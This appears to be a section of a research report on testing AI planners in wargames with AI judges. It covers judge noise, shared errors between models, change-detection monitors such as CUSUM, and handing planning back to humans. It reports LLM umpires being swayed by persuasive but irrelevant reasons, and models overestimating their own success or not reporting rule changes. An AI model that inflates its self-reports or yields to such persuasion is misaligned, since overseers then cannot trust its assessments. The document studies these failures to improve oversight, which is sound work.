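Epstein compared four ways of deciding outcomes: the rulebook alone, a single AI judge that could adjust the rulebook's figure, a single AI judge that ruled freely, and a panel of four AI judges whose median estimate decided. The single judges were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each ruled again on the same actions, and the share of outcomes it changed was its noise floor.

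| Judge | Adjusting the rulebook's figure | Ruling freely |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one judge model with the other changed 7.7 per cent of outcomes when the judge adjusted the rulebook's figure and 17.5 per cent when it ruled freely. Both percentages are only about 3 points higher than random variation in the judges' own rulings would produce, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. A tester who wants steady rulings would therefore gain more by giving the judge a starting figure than by choosing between these two models.

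A tester who compares only the totals can miss most of the disagreement between the rulebook and the panel. Of the 378 actions, 271 succeeded under the rulebook and 279 under the panel. The totals differ by only 8, but the panel changed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The same convoy might therefore get through under one method and be destroyed under the other.

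Epstein also traced the original exercise's conclusions back to the rulings behind them. One conclusion rested on 190 rulings and held in all nine games the first time each adjudicator ruled. Another, which rested on 15, held in six games under the rulebook and nine under the panel, and the count changed every time a judge ruled again. Small umpired tests of a planner also rest on few rulings, so their results can change in the same way. If a single free ruling decides each of five games, and the judge would change 15 per cent of its rulings, there is a 56 per cent chance that a second reading would change at least one result.

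The AI judges gave little warning of doubtful rulings. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel also did not predict which outcomes would differ from the rulebook's. This comparison is a weak test of whether disagreement is informative, because the rulebook may have been wrong and Epstein did not run the panel twice. The result is therefore not a good reason to stop recording the spread of human umpires' estimates.

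These results measure how consistent the rulings were, but not whether they were correct. No human umpires ruled on the same actions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more consistent or more accurate. The scripted players could not react to a new ruling, and all nine games came from one exercise. The repeat runs came six weeks after the originals, so changes to the models may explain some of the noise. Epstein founded a consultancy that runs wargames and could benefit if testers adopt these methods.

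### What an inconsistent judge does to a test

The effect on a test can be calculated. In the earlier comparison, the frozen planner delivered 0.50 of its convoys after the drone arrived and the adaptive planner delivered 0.70. Now suppose a judge decides whether each convoy arrived, and two rulings on the same convoy differ 15 per cent of the time. If each ruling is wrong with probability *e*, independently and equally often in both directions, two rulings differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

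2e(1 − e) = 0.15, so e ≈ 0.08.

A planner whose true success rate is *p* then appears to have a rate of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

The frozen planner still scores 0.50, but the adaptive planner scores 0.67, so the test measures the true gap of 0.20 as about 0.17. The sample-size formula used earlier now gives about 135 runs per planner instead of 93. If two rulings differed only 6 per cent of the time, the measured gap would be 0.19 and the test would need about 106 runs per planner.

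The errors may not be symmetric. A lenient judge might pass 16 per cent of the convoys that were really lost and never fail one that arrived. The planners would then score 0.58 and 0.75, both too high, but the gap would again be about 0.17. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses a standard measure of judge quality that covers both cases:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

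Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. The apparent gap is the true gap multiplied by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is about 0.84 in both examples.

This holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both planners. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that unequal accuracy can reverse the result, and that adding more cases only makes the biased estimate more precise. Suppose a judge underestimates the drone and passes half of the northern convoys that would be lost, but judges the southern ones correctly. The frozen planner, which stays north, then scores 75 in 100 and the adaptive one scores 70, even though the adaptive one is better.

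Fiedler found a reversal of this kind when AI judges marked two language models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. A comparison that applied the same correction to both models confidently favored the wrong model.

Testers can have people rule on a sample of the same cases, use those rulings to estimate the AI judge's error rates, and then correct its scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the method. The corrected rate is (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / J, which brings the adaptive planner's 0.67 back to 0.70. Fiedler's result suggests taking a separate sample for each planner. After a rule change, however, the corrected rate only estimates how the human umpires would have ruled, and they may never have seen the new drone either.

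### Detecting a change and isolating its cause

NATO's SAS-139 research group, which studied wargames used for analysis, distinguishes a game's ability to detect a change from its ability to isolate the cause. An inconsistent judge mainly weakens detection, and more runs can make up for that. Isolating the cause becomes difficult if the testers change judges when they change the rules.

Testers can accidentally change the scorer at the same time as the rules. Suppose the simulator scores the convoys before the drone arrives, and a panel scores them afterwards because the simulator can't model the drone. If the frozen planner's score falls from 90 to 45, part of the fall may be because the panel is stricter than the simulator. To check, the testers can have the panel also score a sample of convoys from before the change. They should not tell the panel which planner wrote each plan.

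Epstein's replay isolated the judge's effect unusually well because the actions and die rolls stayed the same, but nobody could respond to a ruling. In a live game, Blue might abandon the bridge after losing its first convoy there, so one changed ruling could alter every later move. A tester who needs to know how a planner reacts has to let the game continue, and then cannot attribute each later difference to one ruling.

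### Language models as umpires

Wargamers have begun to use language models as umpires partly because human umpires are slow. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a system that makes more than 200 rulings an hour, compared with 15 to 20 for people. The two-planner test above needs 270 rulings, one for each run. At these rates, the system would finish them in less than an hour and a half, and a human umpire would need roughly two working days.

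The system's developers trained it on 45,000 expert rulings and report 89 per cent reliability when its decisions are compared with those of human umpires. Its other training material includes US Army games dating back to 1975. High agreement on familiar kinds of move is weak evidence of how well the system would judge a new weapon. The experts' past rulings can't reflect lessons nobody had yet learned, so the system could apply an outdated assumption, and do so faster and more consistently than any person.

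The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports mixed results from the centre's first experiment of this kind, in November 2025. A game that AI ran by itself had a coherent story but "critical procedural failures". When people worked with the AI, it taught the rules well but made mistakes applying them. Its rulings became clearer and followed the rules much more closely after staff put the rules into a structured format. The centre gave no error rates, but the improvement fits Epstein's finding that a judge is steadier when it starts from a written rule.

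*Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes how faculty at the US Army War College used language models to help umpire a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The faculty gave the model both sides' plans and asked it to recommend an outcome, without telling it what to look for. It compared how the plans balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of force, and how they involved allies. Those criteria are reasonable, but a plan could meet all three and still run out of fuel. The faculty decided the results of large battles themselves, left the model to estimate losses, and corrected details it had made up.

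Persuasive writing is a particular problem for an AI umpire because a language-model planner can produce plenty of it. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as umpires in a horror role-playing game. The models had to decide whether an action was risky enough to need a dice roll. On average, they were wrong 3.6 per cent of the time when the player stated the action plainly, and 17 per cent when the player added a plausible but irrelevant reason, such as a claim that a wall's rough bricks would make it easy to climb.

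Nearly all the mistakes favoured the player. The models let 9.3 per cent of risky actions succeed without a roll but required an unnecessary roll for only 0.08 per cent of routine ones. Newer models were not consistently better. Military umpires face different questions, but testers can still use the simple remedy of giving the judge a plain list of the planner's orders without its explanation of why they will work.

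*Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* (2025) describes how Dstl tried language models in a less risky role, answering analysts' questions about a finished simulation. An analyst can check such an answer against the simulation's records, which is not possible with a ruling on a new kind of attack.

### When the planner and the judge make the same mistake

A judge that runs on the same language model as the planner is likely to miss the same things, just as a copy playing Red would. Using a model from another company may help less than testers expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers, then compared their mistakes with trusted labels. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

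n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges built from five small models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

When two models each err 8 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, one is wrong in about 60 per cent of the cases where the other is wrong. If a planner and its judge had the same error rate and correlation, the judge would approve about 60 per cent of the planner's mistakes, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, since choosing between two answers is a different task from planning a convoy.

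An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers as between models from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different type of AI judge tended to err on the same cases as language models. Adding smaller models made the judges' errors more independent overall. Eleven judges of mixed ability were equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, although their majority verdicts were slightly less accurate than those of the three leading models.

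Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that umpires were more easily swayed by text from their own family of models. This eases concern about writing style, but an umpire and a planner could still share assumptions, such as that drones cannot reach the northern road.

Shared assumptions can also come from documents. At the War College, students used a language model to help write their plans, and the umpires' model compared them with material from the students' courses. If that material underestimated drones, the plans and the rulings could contain the same error even if the two models had nothing in common. A human umpire who had taught the course might make it too.

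The judge therefore needs the updated loss rate even when the planner does not have it. Testers can also slip in a few plans they know are bad, such as sending every convoy north after the drone arrives. If the judge approves those plans, the testers should not use its other rulings on the northern route.

### A wrong rule or an inconsistent judge?

The alternative to an inconsistent judge is to keep using the old rule. With the old northern loss rate of 0.10, the simulator scores the frozen planner at 90 in 100 and the adaptive one at 70, which is the wrong order. In a small test of 20 convoys per planner, the simulator would put the frozen planner ahead about 93 per cent of the time. A judge whose rulings vary by 15 per cent, but who is right on average about the drone, would put the adaptive planner ahead about 82 per cent of the time, with some ties. More runs would make the judge's ranking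 more reliable, but would make the old rule almost certain to rank the planners wrongly.

Free judgement is better than a fixed scoring rule when the rule change has reversed the right choice and the judge knows about the change. When the right choice is unaffected, a fixed one is better because it treats every planner the same. If it turns out to be wrong, the testers can also correct it once and recalculate every result, which they cannot do with hundreds of separate opinions.

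A fixed rule can be applied consistently and still be a poor test. Epstein's rulebook based the target on the player's own claimed odds, and improved the roll when the player listed more arguments for an action than against it. A planner could therefore raise its score by claiming better odds and listing more arguments in its favor.

Most moves in a test will not involve the new weapon, so testers can leave those to the simulator. If one move in three needs a free ruling, and 15 per cent of those rulings would change on a second reading, only 5 per cent of all outcomes are uncertain for that reason. Epstein recommends publishing the judge's share of the score, its noise floor, and the number of rulings behind each conclusion.

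For moves that involve the new weapon, umpires can agree on a provisional figure and use it for the whole test, but the figure may be wrong. The five umpires' earlier estimates of the drone's effect ranged from 0.20 to 0.90. The southern route loses 0.30, so going south is right under three of those estimates and wrong under the other two.

The testers can instead score the plan against all five estimates of the northern loss rate. Moving south loses 10 extra convoys in 100 if the true rate is 0.20, while staying north loses 60 extra if it is 0.90. Unless the testers have good reason to trust the low estimates more than the high ones, they can credit the planner for moving south without waiting to learn the true rate.

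## How can a failure be noticed while the system is in use?

During use, unlike in a test, nobody knows which convoy was the first to meet Red's new drone, so the staff have to infer the change from incoming reports. The most general method is to have the planner record a prediction before each event, compare it with what happens, and raise an alarm when the mismatch is too large to put down to chance.

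### Recording the prediction first

A search planner can take its prediction from its forward model. A learned policy may need a second model to predict results. A language model will give a number if the staff ask for one, but that number may not come from any calculation. For every type of planner, the record should also state when the convoy should arrive and what must be true along the way, such as a bridge being open, because these expectations can prove wrong before Blue loses a convoy.

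*EvoBelief*, the language-model system that tracks its own rules, specifies before each experiment which results would support a rule and which would count against it. A result counts as neither if the required conditions never arose or the outcome was unclear. A convoy staff could keep its record just as strictly. For example, a convoy that turned back in a snowstorm would not count as evidence for or against the northern loss rate.

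### A running total for the northern route

One lost convoy proves little on a route that loses one in ten anyway. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from many convoys. In the invented convoy example, it compares two explanations, a northern loss rate of 0.10 and one of 0.50. Each result changes a running total by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is under the second explanation:

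loss: ln(0.50 / 0.10) = ln 5 = +1.61

safe arrival: ln(0.50 / 0.90) = −0.59

The total never falls below zero. If ℓₙ is the change from convoy *n*, the new total is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ).

If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 4.6, three losses in a row trigger it by bringing the total to 4.83. The losses do not have to be consecutive. A loss, an arrival and three more losses bring the total to 1.61, 1.02, 2.63, 4.24 and then 5.85, which also triggers the alarm.

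The floor at zero keeps a long quiet period from hiding a change. Without it, the total would fall by an average of 0.37 per convoy while the loss rate is 0.10, reaching about −37 after 100 convoys. After the drone arrived, the total would then take about 80 more convoys to reach the alarm level.

At a loss rate of 0.50, the total rises on average by 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 per convoy. Dividing the threshold of 4.6 by 0.51 gives an average detection delay of about nine convoys. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the threshold can be set at the logarithm of the desired average time between false alarms. Since ln 100 is 4.6, this threshold gives an average of at least 100 convoys between false alarms. In this example the true average is longer, because the total moves in large jumps and usually overshoots the threshold.

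| Alarm threshold | Average delay once the drone arrives | Average time between false alarms | Chance of a false alarm in the first 50 convoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 5 convoys | 60 convoys | 56% |
| 4.6 | 9 convoys | 560 convoys | 8% |
| 6.9 | 13 convoys | 6,000 convoys | under 1% |

Each time false alarms are made about ten times rarer, detection takes about four convoys longer. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports a similar trade-off for a related test on different data, where cutting the chance of a false alarm from 5.9 to 0.56 per cent lengthened the average delay from 8.9 to 13.9 observations.

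The best threshold depends on how much a false alarm adds to Blue's expected losses. Each convoy that goes north after the drone arrives adds 0.20 to those losses, as does each convoy that a false alarm sends south. Suppose the drone arrives after 100 convoys and each false alarm keeps Blue on the southern route for ten. The lowest, middle and highest thresholds then add about 4.2, 2.1 and 2.7 convoys to Blue's expected losses, so the middle one is best. If the staff can dismiss a false alarm after only two convoys, the figures become 1.6, 1.8 and 2.7, and the lowest threshold is best. A headquarters that can check alarms quickly can therefore use a more sensitive threshold.

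A simpler rule is to wait for a run of failures. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) starts adapting when the same predicted effect fails twice in a row. That suits a game in which a correct rule nearly always holds. On the northern route, two straight losses would occur about once every 110 convoys even with no drone. Waiting for three would reduce these false alarms to about one every 1,110 convoys, but detection would take 14 convoys on average. The running total with a threshold of 6.9 reacts slightly sooner than the three-loss rule and gives a fifth as many false alarms, because it still counts losses that are separated by a safe arrival.

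All these figures depend on the old rate of 0.10 being right. Blue based it on 2 losses in 20 convoys, but a true rate of 0.19 would produce two losses or fewer about a quarter of the time. At 0.19, the alarm set at 4.6 would go off about every 75 convoys even if nothing on the road had changed. Those alarms would still be useful, because they would show the staff that the original estimate was too low.

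### How well have agents detected changes?

The teams in SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme that hid rule changes from AI developers, had to report a change as soon as they detected one. Holder and colleagues define three scores for these reports. The first is the share of trials in which the agent raised an alarm after the change and none before it. The second is the detection delay, counted only in those trials. The third is the share of trials with at least one false alarm before the change.

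The scores need to be read together. In trials where the drone arrives at convoy 51 of 100, the alarm set at 4.6 would correctly detect it about 92 per cent of the time. The alarm set at 2.3 has a shorter delay but would correctly detect the drone only 44 per cent of the time, because in most trials it would already have gone off before the drone arrived. The delay can also make a detector that catches only obvious changes look better than it is, because the trials it misses are not counted.

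*An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a Monopoly-playing program that looks for differences between the board and its prediction of the board's next state. In 200 tournaments with changes its developers had devised, the program correctly detected every change. An outside team then ran 500 tournaments with more than 50 hidden changes. The program correctly detected the change in 72 per cent of trials where an existing feature had a new value, such as a higher jail fine, but in only 31 per cent of those with new kinds of object and 23 per cent of those with a rearranged board. A developer's own tests are therefore poor evidence of how often a monitor will notice an enemy's changes.

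Despite poor detection, the player won 78 per cent of its games on the rearranged boards, about the same as before the change.

In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues report a larger study in a version of Minecraft, where an agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick. The agent checks that the preconditions of each step in its plan hold before taking it, then compares the effects with those it expected. Outside evaluators used 288 changes to the game in 864 tournaments of 50 games, with each change starting after 5 to 20 games. The developers had seen 216 of the changes.

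| Version of the agent | Correctly detected | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares expected and observed effects | 83.3% | 3.2% | 0.7 games |
| Also models other players and learns new actions | 88.7% | 1.6% | 0.4 games |
| Looks only for unfamiliar images | 56.6% | 34.1% | 3.4 games |

The version with the best detection scores completed 61.9 per cent of tasks after a change, slightly fewer than the basic version's 64.4 per cent. Goel and colleagues ran each version only once, so this difference may be due to chance.

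The image detector scored 56.6 per cent, but an alarm that went off at random, with a 4 per cent chance in each game, would correctly detect about 48 per cent of these trials. The random alarm would take about 14 games to do so, longer than the image detector, which shows that the images did carry some information. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report in *OpenMIND* that removing a detector that raised nearly random alarms from their Angry Birds agent reduced both its false alarms and its share of correct detections. Most of the trials contained a change, so extra alarms were often correct, which is another reason to include trials in which nothing changes.

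Results also varied with the kind of change. The basic Minecraft agent correctly detected the change in 96 per cent of trials with new objects, but in 61 per cent of trials where another player could do something new. In one of the hardest cases, a rival became willing to trade but behaved as usual until somebody approached it. The component that monitored other players never detected this change.

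### Broken preconditions and unfamiliar inputs

Checking a plan's preconditions can reveal a failure before any loss. If the plan requires an open bridge and a scout finds it closed, the staff can tell without statistics that the plan has failed. But the check covers only the conditions someone has written down, and people tend to leave out conditions that seem obvious, such as "Red has no drone that can reach this road."

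Another approach is to compare the planner's inputs with its training data. This would catch a ninth missile site in a system built for eight, but it would miss the drone, which leaves the planner's input unchanged. *WATCH* (2025) presents a monitor that distinguishes between the two cases. It adjusts to mildly unfamiliar inputs, and raises an alarm when the same inputs start to lead to different results or when inputs are too unfamiliar to adjust to.

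Some newer monitors also don't require a guess at the new loss rate, such as the 0.50 used in the CUSUM test. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes one for systems that answer questions from documents. In simulated use, it detected harmful changes as often as CUSUM did when CUSUM was given the true new error rate, except when that rate was close to the permitted limit. Every harmful change triggered an alarm within 5,000 queries. An online service might receive that many in an hour, but a headquarters that sends one convoy a day would take almost 14 years to send 5,000.

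The promised rate of false alarms may be uncertain. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports few false alarms on the data tested but notes that this is unproven for longer periods. Wars have few long, quiet periods in which to measure the rate.

### Can a language model tell when it is wrong?

An officer can easily ask the planner how confident it is, but the answer may not reveal a failure. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. When the models reviewed finished work, they overestimated its chance of success. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent against a true success rate of 35 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77 against 22, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61 against 27. During the work, Claude's confidence fell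 in 97 per cent of cases, but it fell about as much when the work succeeded as when it failed, so an officer who treated growing doubt as a warning would have learned almost nothing from it.

Developers have since replaced these models, but later tests of smaller models produced similar results. In *Blind Spots* (2026), several models predicted their success at computer tasks before starting, and all were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

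*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the numbers could still help rank cases by risk, although they were too high to serve as probabilities. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, got better estimates by training a simple model on signals from an agent's whole run. Training the agent itself on real outcomes also helped in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), but the agent learned which tasks it tended to fail rather than which attempts would fail. A planner trained this way might rate night crossings as risky without detecting that tonight's is riskier than last night's. Both training methods also rely on past results, which a rule change can make obsolete.

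Disagreement between models is a good reason to look more closely, but agreement doesn't rule out a failure, because models can share the same error. In 87 per cent of cases, the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues agreed on whether the work would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs first, agreement fell to 44 per cent and the share of shared predictions that were right rose to 38 per cent. In the convoy example, three models that read the same briefing would all report a northern loss rate of 0.10, and their agreement would be no evidence about the drone.

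A model may fail to report that the rules have changed. In the hidden-rule tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right about 83 per cent of the changes it reported but found only 58 per cent of those that had occurred. GPT-6 Luna described the rule the same way before and after the change in about two-thirds of the eligible cases, and it had rarely rechecked old results. Models that rechecked more old results during a run were generally better at identifying what had changed in that run. Staff could therefore have the planner retest its older assumptions on a schedule, rather than only when it detects a possible change.

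### Rare events, slow drift and bad reports

Nine convoys take three days if Blue sends three a day, but nine weeks if it sends one a week. If important changes arrive every eight weeks on average, there is about a two in three chance that another will come within those nine weeks. The wait is far longer when losses are rare. A rise from 1 loss in 1,000 to 1 in 200 is also fivefold, but detecting it with the same threshold would take roughly 1,100 convoys. The staff can shorten the wait by monitoring events that happen more often than losses, such as drone sightings, damaged trucks and late arrivals, which give them more to compare with the planner's predictions.

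Small changes are also slow to detect. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the average of a noisy measurement shifts by a tenth of its usual spread. Nobody could see the shift on a chart, and CUSUM took 60 measurements to detect it. A lower threshold would have caught it sooner but would have raised a false alarm long before the shift. On the northern route, a rise to 0.35 is just enough to make the south the better choice. The alarm would go off after about 17 convoys, but each of them adds only 0.05 to Blue's expected losses, so the whole delay adds less than one convoy.

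When the loss rate rises slowly, the running total does not tend to rise until the rate passes 0.27. That is convenient here, because north remains the better route up to 0.30. The greater danger is that the staff will recalculate the "normal" rate every month from the latest convoys. A slow increase then becomes part of the normal rate, and the alarm never goes off. They should instead measure against the rate on which they based the plan.

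Late reports add to the delay. If news arrives five convoys late, a delay of nine convoys becomes 14. News may also arrive unevenly, because a convoy that gets through can report at once, while a destroyed one is at first only overdue. A staff that counts only confirmed results will therefore overestimate how often convoys get through. The staff can see which results are missing if they enter convoys in the order they left and mark overdue ones as unresolved.

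False reports can do more damage than late ones. If radio failures lead the staff to record one in ten safe convoys as lost, the apparent loss rate rises from 0.10 to 0.19, and false alarms come about every 75 convoys instead of every 560. If the staff instead record one in ten destroyed convoys as safe, the average delay in detecting a failure rises only from about 9 convoys to 11 or 12.

### Routes nobody uses

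A monitor on the northern road cannot detect that the southern one has become safer. If the loss rate in the south fell from 0.30 to 0.02, a running total for that road would need about 17 convoys to reach 4.6. A planner that sends one convoy in 20 south would have to dispatch about 330 in all to get there. Likewise, after Blue abandons the north, nobody is there to notice when the drone leaves.

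Thai and colleagues' Monopoly agent could not discover a new rule about selling hotels, because a player who owns hotels is usually winning and has no reason to sell. They suggest having the agent try actions it has not taken before, though they accept that this may hurt its results for a while.

### An enemy who knows about the monitor

CUSUM assumes that losses occur by chance, but Red can choose its targets. A loss adds 1.61 to the total and three safe arrivals subtract 1.76, so Red can destroy every fourth convoy indefinitely without the total rising above 1.61. Measured in convoys, this gains Red little, since a loss rate of 0.25 still leaves the north safer than the south. But if those convoys carry all the garrison's fuel, Red can destroy all of it without setting off the alarm. A separate total for fuel convoys would set off the alarm after the third loss.

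Red can also set off the alarm deliberately. It might destroy three northern convoys in a row, then attack in the south once Blue has moved there. Blue would be right to conclude that something had changed in the north, but would have moved as Red intended. Keeping the threshold secret helps a little, but varying the response to an alarm helps more because it makes it harder for Red to predict where Blue will go.

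If an enemy holds back a new method until a decisive attack, there are no earlier losses from it to detect. Before Ukraine launched drones from trucks near Russian air bases in June 2025, a monitor tracking attacks on the most distant bases would have shown nothing unusual. No alarm threshold solves this problem, because the first data come from the disastrous attack itself.

### What a person can notice first

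People can use evidence that never appears in the loss records. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's intelligence analysts used Red's training to foresee Van Riper's missile attack before Red had sunk anything. A staff can look for such evidence systematically by listing a plan's assumptions and, next to each, an observation that would cast doubt on it. The entries below are invented.

| Assumption behind the northern route | Observation that would cast doubt on it |
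|---|---|
| Red's drones cannot reach the road | Drone wreckage beside the road |
| Blue's jammers stop most drones | A captured drone that has no radio |
| Red attacks every convoy it can | A drone follows three convoys and leaves them alone |
| Trucks can go round the bridge | Rain floods the bypass |

The third entry would look like good news in the statistics because three more convoys arrived safely, but an officer might recognise it as a rehearsal.

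People also notice when the numbers make no sense. Complaints from air commanders exposed the outdated night-flying figure in the Rand simulation. A monitor that took its predictions from the same software would have found nothing wrong. Holder and colleagues report that people were still better than AI agents at handling unexpected changes in Angry Birds, though that comparison predates the models of late 2026.

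But people also see patterns in chance events. Even with no drone on the road, 100 northern convoys are more likely than not to include two losses in a row, and a nervous staff could invent an explanation for them. Observation and statistics work better together. In the earlier calculation, a planner set to assume a 2 per cent chance of a new drone stopped using the northern road after three straight losses, while one set to assume 20 per cent stopped after the first. Wreckage beside the road is a good reason to raise the setting from 2 to 20 per cent, and only someone who knows what the wreckage means can do so before the losses begin.

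## When should planning return to people, and will they be ready?

When an alarm goes off or a patrol finds drone wreckage beside the road, the staff still has to decide how much planning to take away from the AI. A handover returns all of it to human planners, but smaller responses are often quicker and sometimes better.

### Responses short of handover

The staff can leave the planner running and attach a warning to its advice. In the invented convoy example, the planner would still recommend the north, but the screen would also show that Red has destroyed three of the last four convoys there, against a forecast of one in ten. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but it protects the trucks only if somebody acts on it.

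If all the unexpected losses come from the northern road, an officer can block that road in the planner, which will then send everything south. The officer doesn't need to estimate the new loss rate, but the staff must know which options the change has affected.

A prepared plan is useful when nobody knows yet how the rules have changed. Blue might have decided before the war that, if its convoys ran into unexplained trouble, it would hold them for three days while the garrison lived on its reserves. The plan is available immediately, but Blue wrote it under the old rules. If it relies on the northern road to evacuate the wounded, it may fail for the same reason as the plan it replaces.

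In replanning, the staff keeps using the AI but changes its rules. An analyst enters a northern loss rate of 0.50, or the umpires' provisional 0.35, and the planner chooses the south with either rate. Replanning is usually the best response when the staff understands the change and can enter it into the planner.

A full handover suits cases where people cannot tell what has changed or the planner cannot represent the change. If Red's drone crews wait for convoys at a bridge, and the planner cannot plan for trucks to cross one at a time, people have to plan the crossing themselves, though they can still leave the AI to schedule drivers and fuel. They should agree at the start what would let the planner resume, such as new loss figures and a successful test against the drone. Otherwise they may hand the job back just because they are tired.

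### The handover threshold

Suppose Blue's human planners take over and split the convoys evenly between the two routes while they investigate. If the drone has arrived, they lose an average of 0.40 per convoy, where the AI planner would have lost 0.50. If nothing has changed, they lose 0.20, where the AI planner would have lost 0.10. The handover therefore reduces the average loss by 0.10 in the first case and increases it by 0.10 in the second.

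Let *p* be the probability, in the staff's judgement, that the rules have changed. Let S be the saving if they have and C the cost if they have not. Handover reduces expected losses when pS is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + S).

If handing planning back to people prevents 0.10 losses per convoy when the rules have changed (S) and adds 0.10 when they haven't (C), handover reduces expected losses once the estimated probability of a change is above 50 per cent. But people plan more slowly than software. If late departures add 0.02 losses per convoy, S falls to 0.08 and C rises to 0.12, so the threshold becomes 0.12 / 0.20, or 60 per cent.

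In the earlier calculation, a staff that initially put the chance of a new drone at 2 per cent raised it to 34 per cent after two straight losses and 72 per cent after three. Under either threshold, it would return planning to people after the third loss. A staff that started at 20 per cent because it had found wreckage would reach 56 per cent after one loss. It would then hand over immediately if delay added no penalty, but would wait for another result if delay added 0.02.

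The table uses the same beliefs to compare an even split with using only one road. It gives expected losses in 100 convoys, starting from the 2 per cent belief and leaving out the effects of delay.

| Straight losses in the north | Belief in a change | All north | Even split | All south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 2 | 34% | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 72% | 39 | 34 | 30 |

The even split never loses the fewest convoys. Using the north loses fewer below 50 per cent, and blocking it loses fewer above 50 per cent. A handover of this kind can therefore be justified only by what people learn from it.

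Suppose the investigation lasts ten convoys. Including the effect of delay, it adds 1.2 losses if nothing has changed and saves 0.8 if the drone has arrived. If the staff then identifies the drone and sends the next 20 convoys south, when the planner would have kept sending them north, that saves another 4.0 losses. The threshold falls to 1.2 / (1.2 + 4.8), or 20 per cent. If the staff has only an even chance of identifying the drone, the threshold is 30 per cent, and if it has no chance, the threshold returns to 60 per cent. The case for handover therefore depends mostly on how well people can work out what has changed.

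### Systems that learn when to defer

Some software can learn to make this choice itself. In "learning to defer", a system learns to answer questions and also to recognise which ones it should pass to a human expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the usual rule. For a case *x* whose correct answer is *y*, let *m* be the expert's answer. The ideal system defers when

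P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

The left side is the chance that the expert is right. The right side is the chance that the most likely answer, *k*, is right, which is the best the software can do alone. Developers estimate both from past cases where they know the correct answer and the expert's answer.

The idea applies to convoys if each safe arrival counts as a success. Under the old rules, the planner has a success rate of 0.90 and the staff's even split has 0.80, so the system keeps the decision. After the drone arrives, the planner's rate falls to 0.50 and the staff's to 0.60, so the system should defer to the staff. But a deferral rule learned before the change still compares 0.90 with 0.80 and keeps the decision, because its input, a waiting convoy, looks the same.

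Mou and colleagues instead address the problem that an expert's accuracy may change. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert has recently been right and adjusts how often it defers to them. In tests with simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, it classified photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech better than standard systems did.

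The method assumes that the task never changes, as Mou and colleagues state. In the convoy example, a change in the task could make deferral worse. After the drone arrives, a system that tracks only the staff would record their success falling from 0.80 to 0.60. It would then pass them fewer decisions, just when they had become better than the planner. The system also observes the staff's accuracy only on the cases it passes to them, so if it never defers, it gets no new evidence about them.

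A system can instead keep learning during use, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). In one simulation, one of the three experts guessed at random, and the system learned to send it few cases. If such a system also updated its estimate of the planner's success, it could eventually respond to the drone. But the system's learning rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, to a tenth of its starting value after 100 cases, so a long quiet period would make it slower to react.

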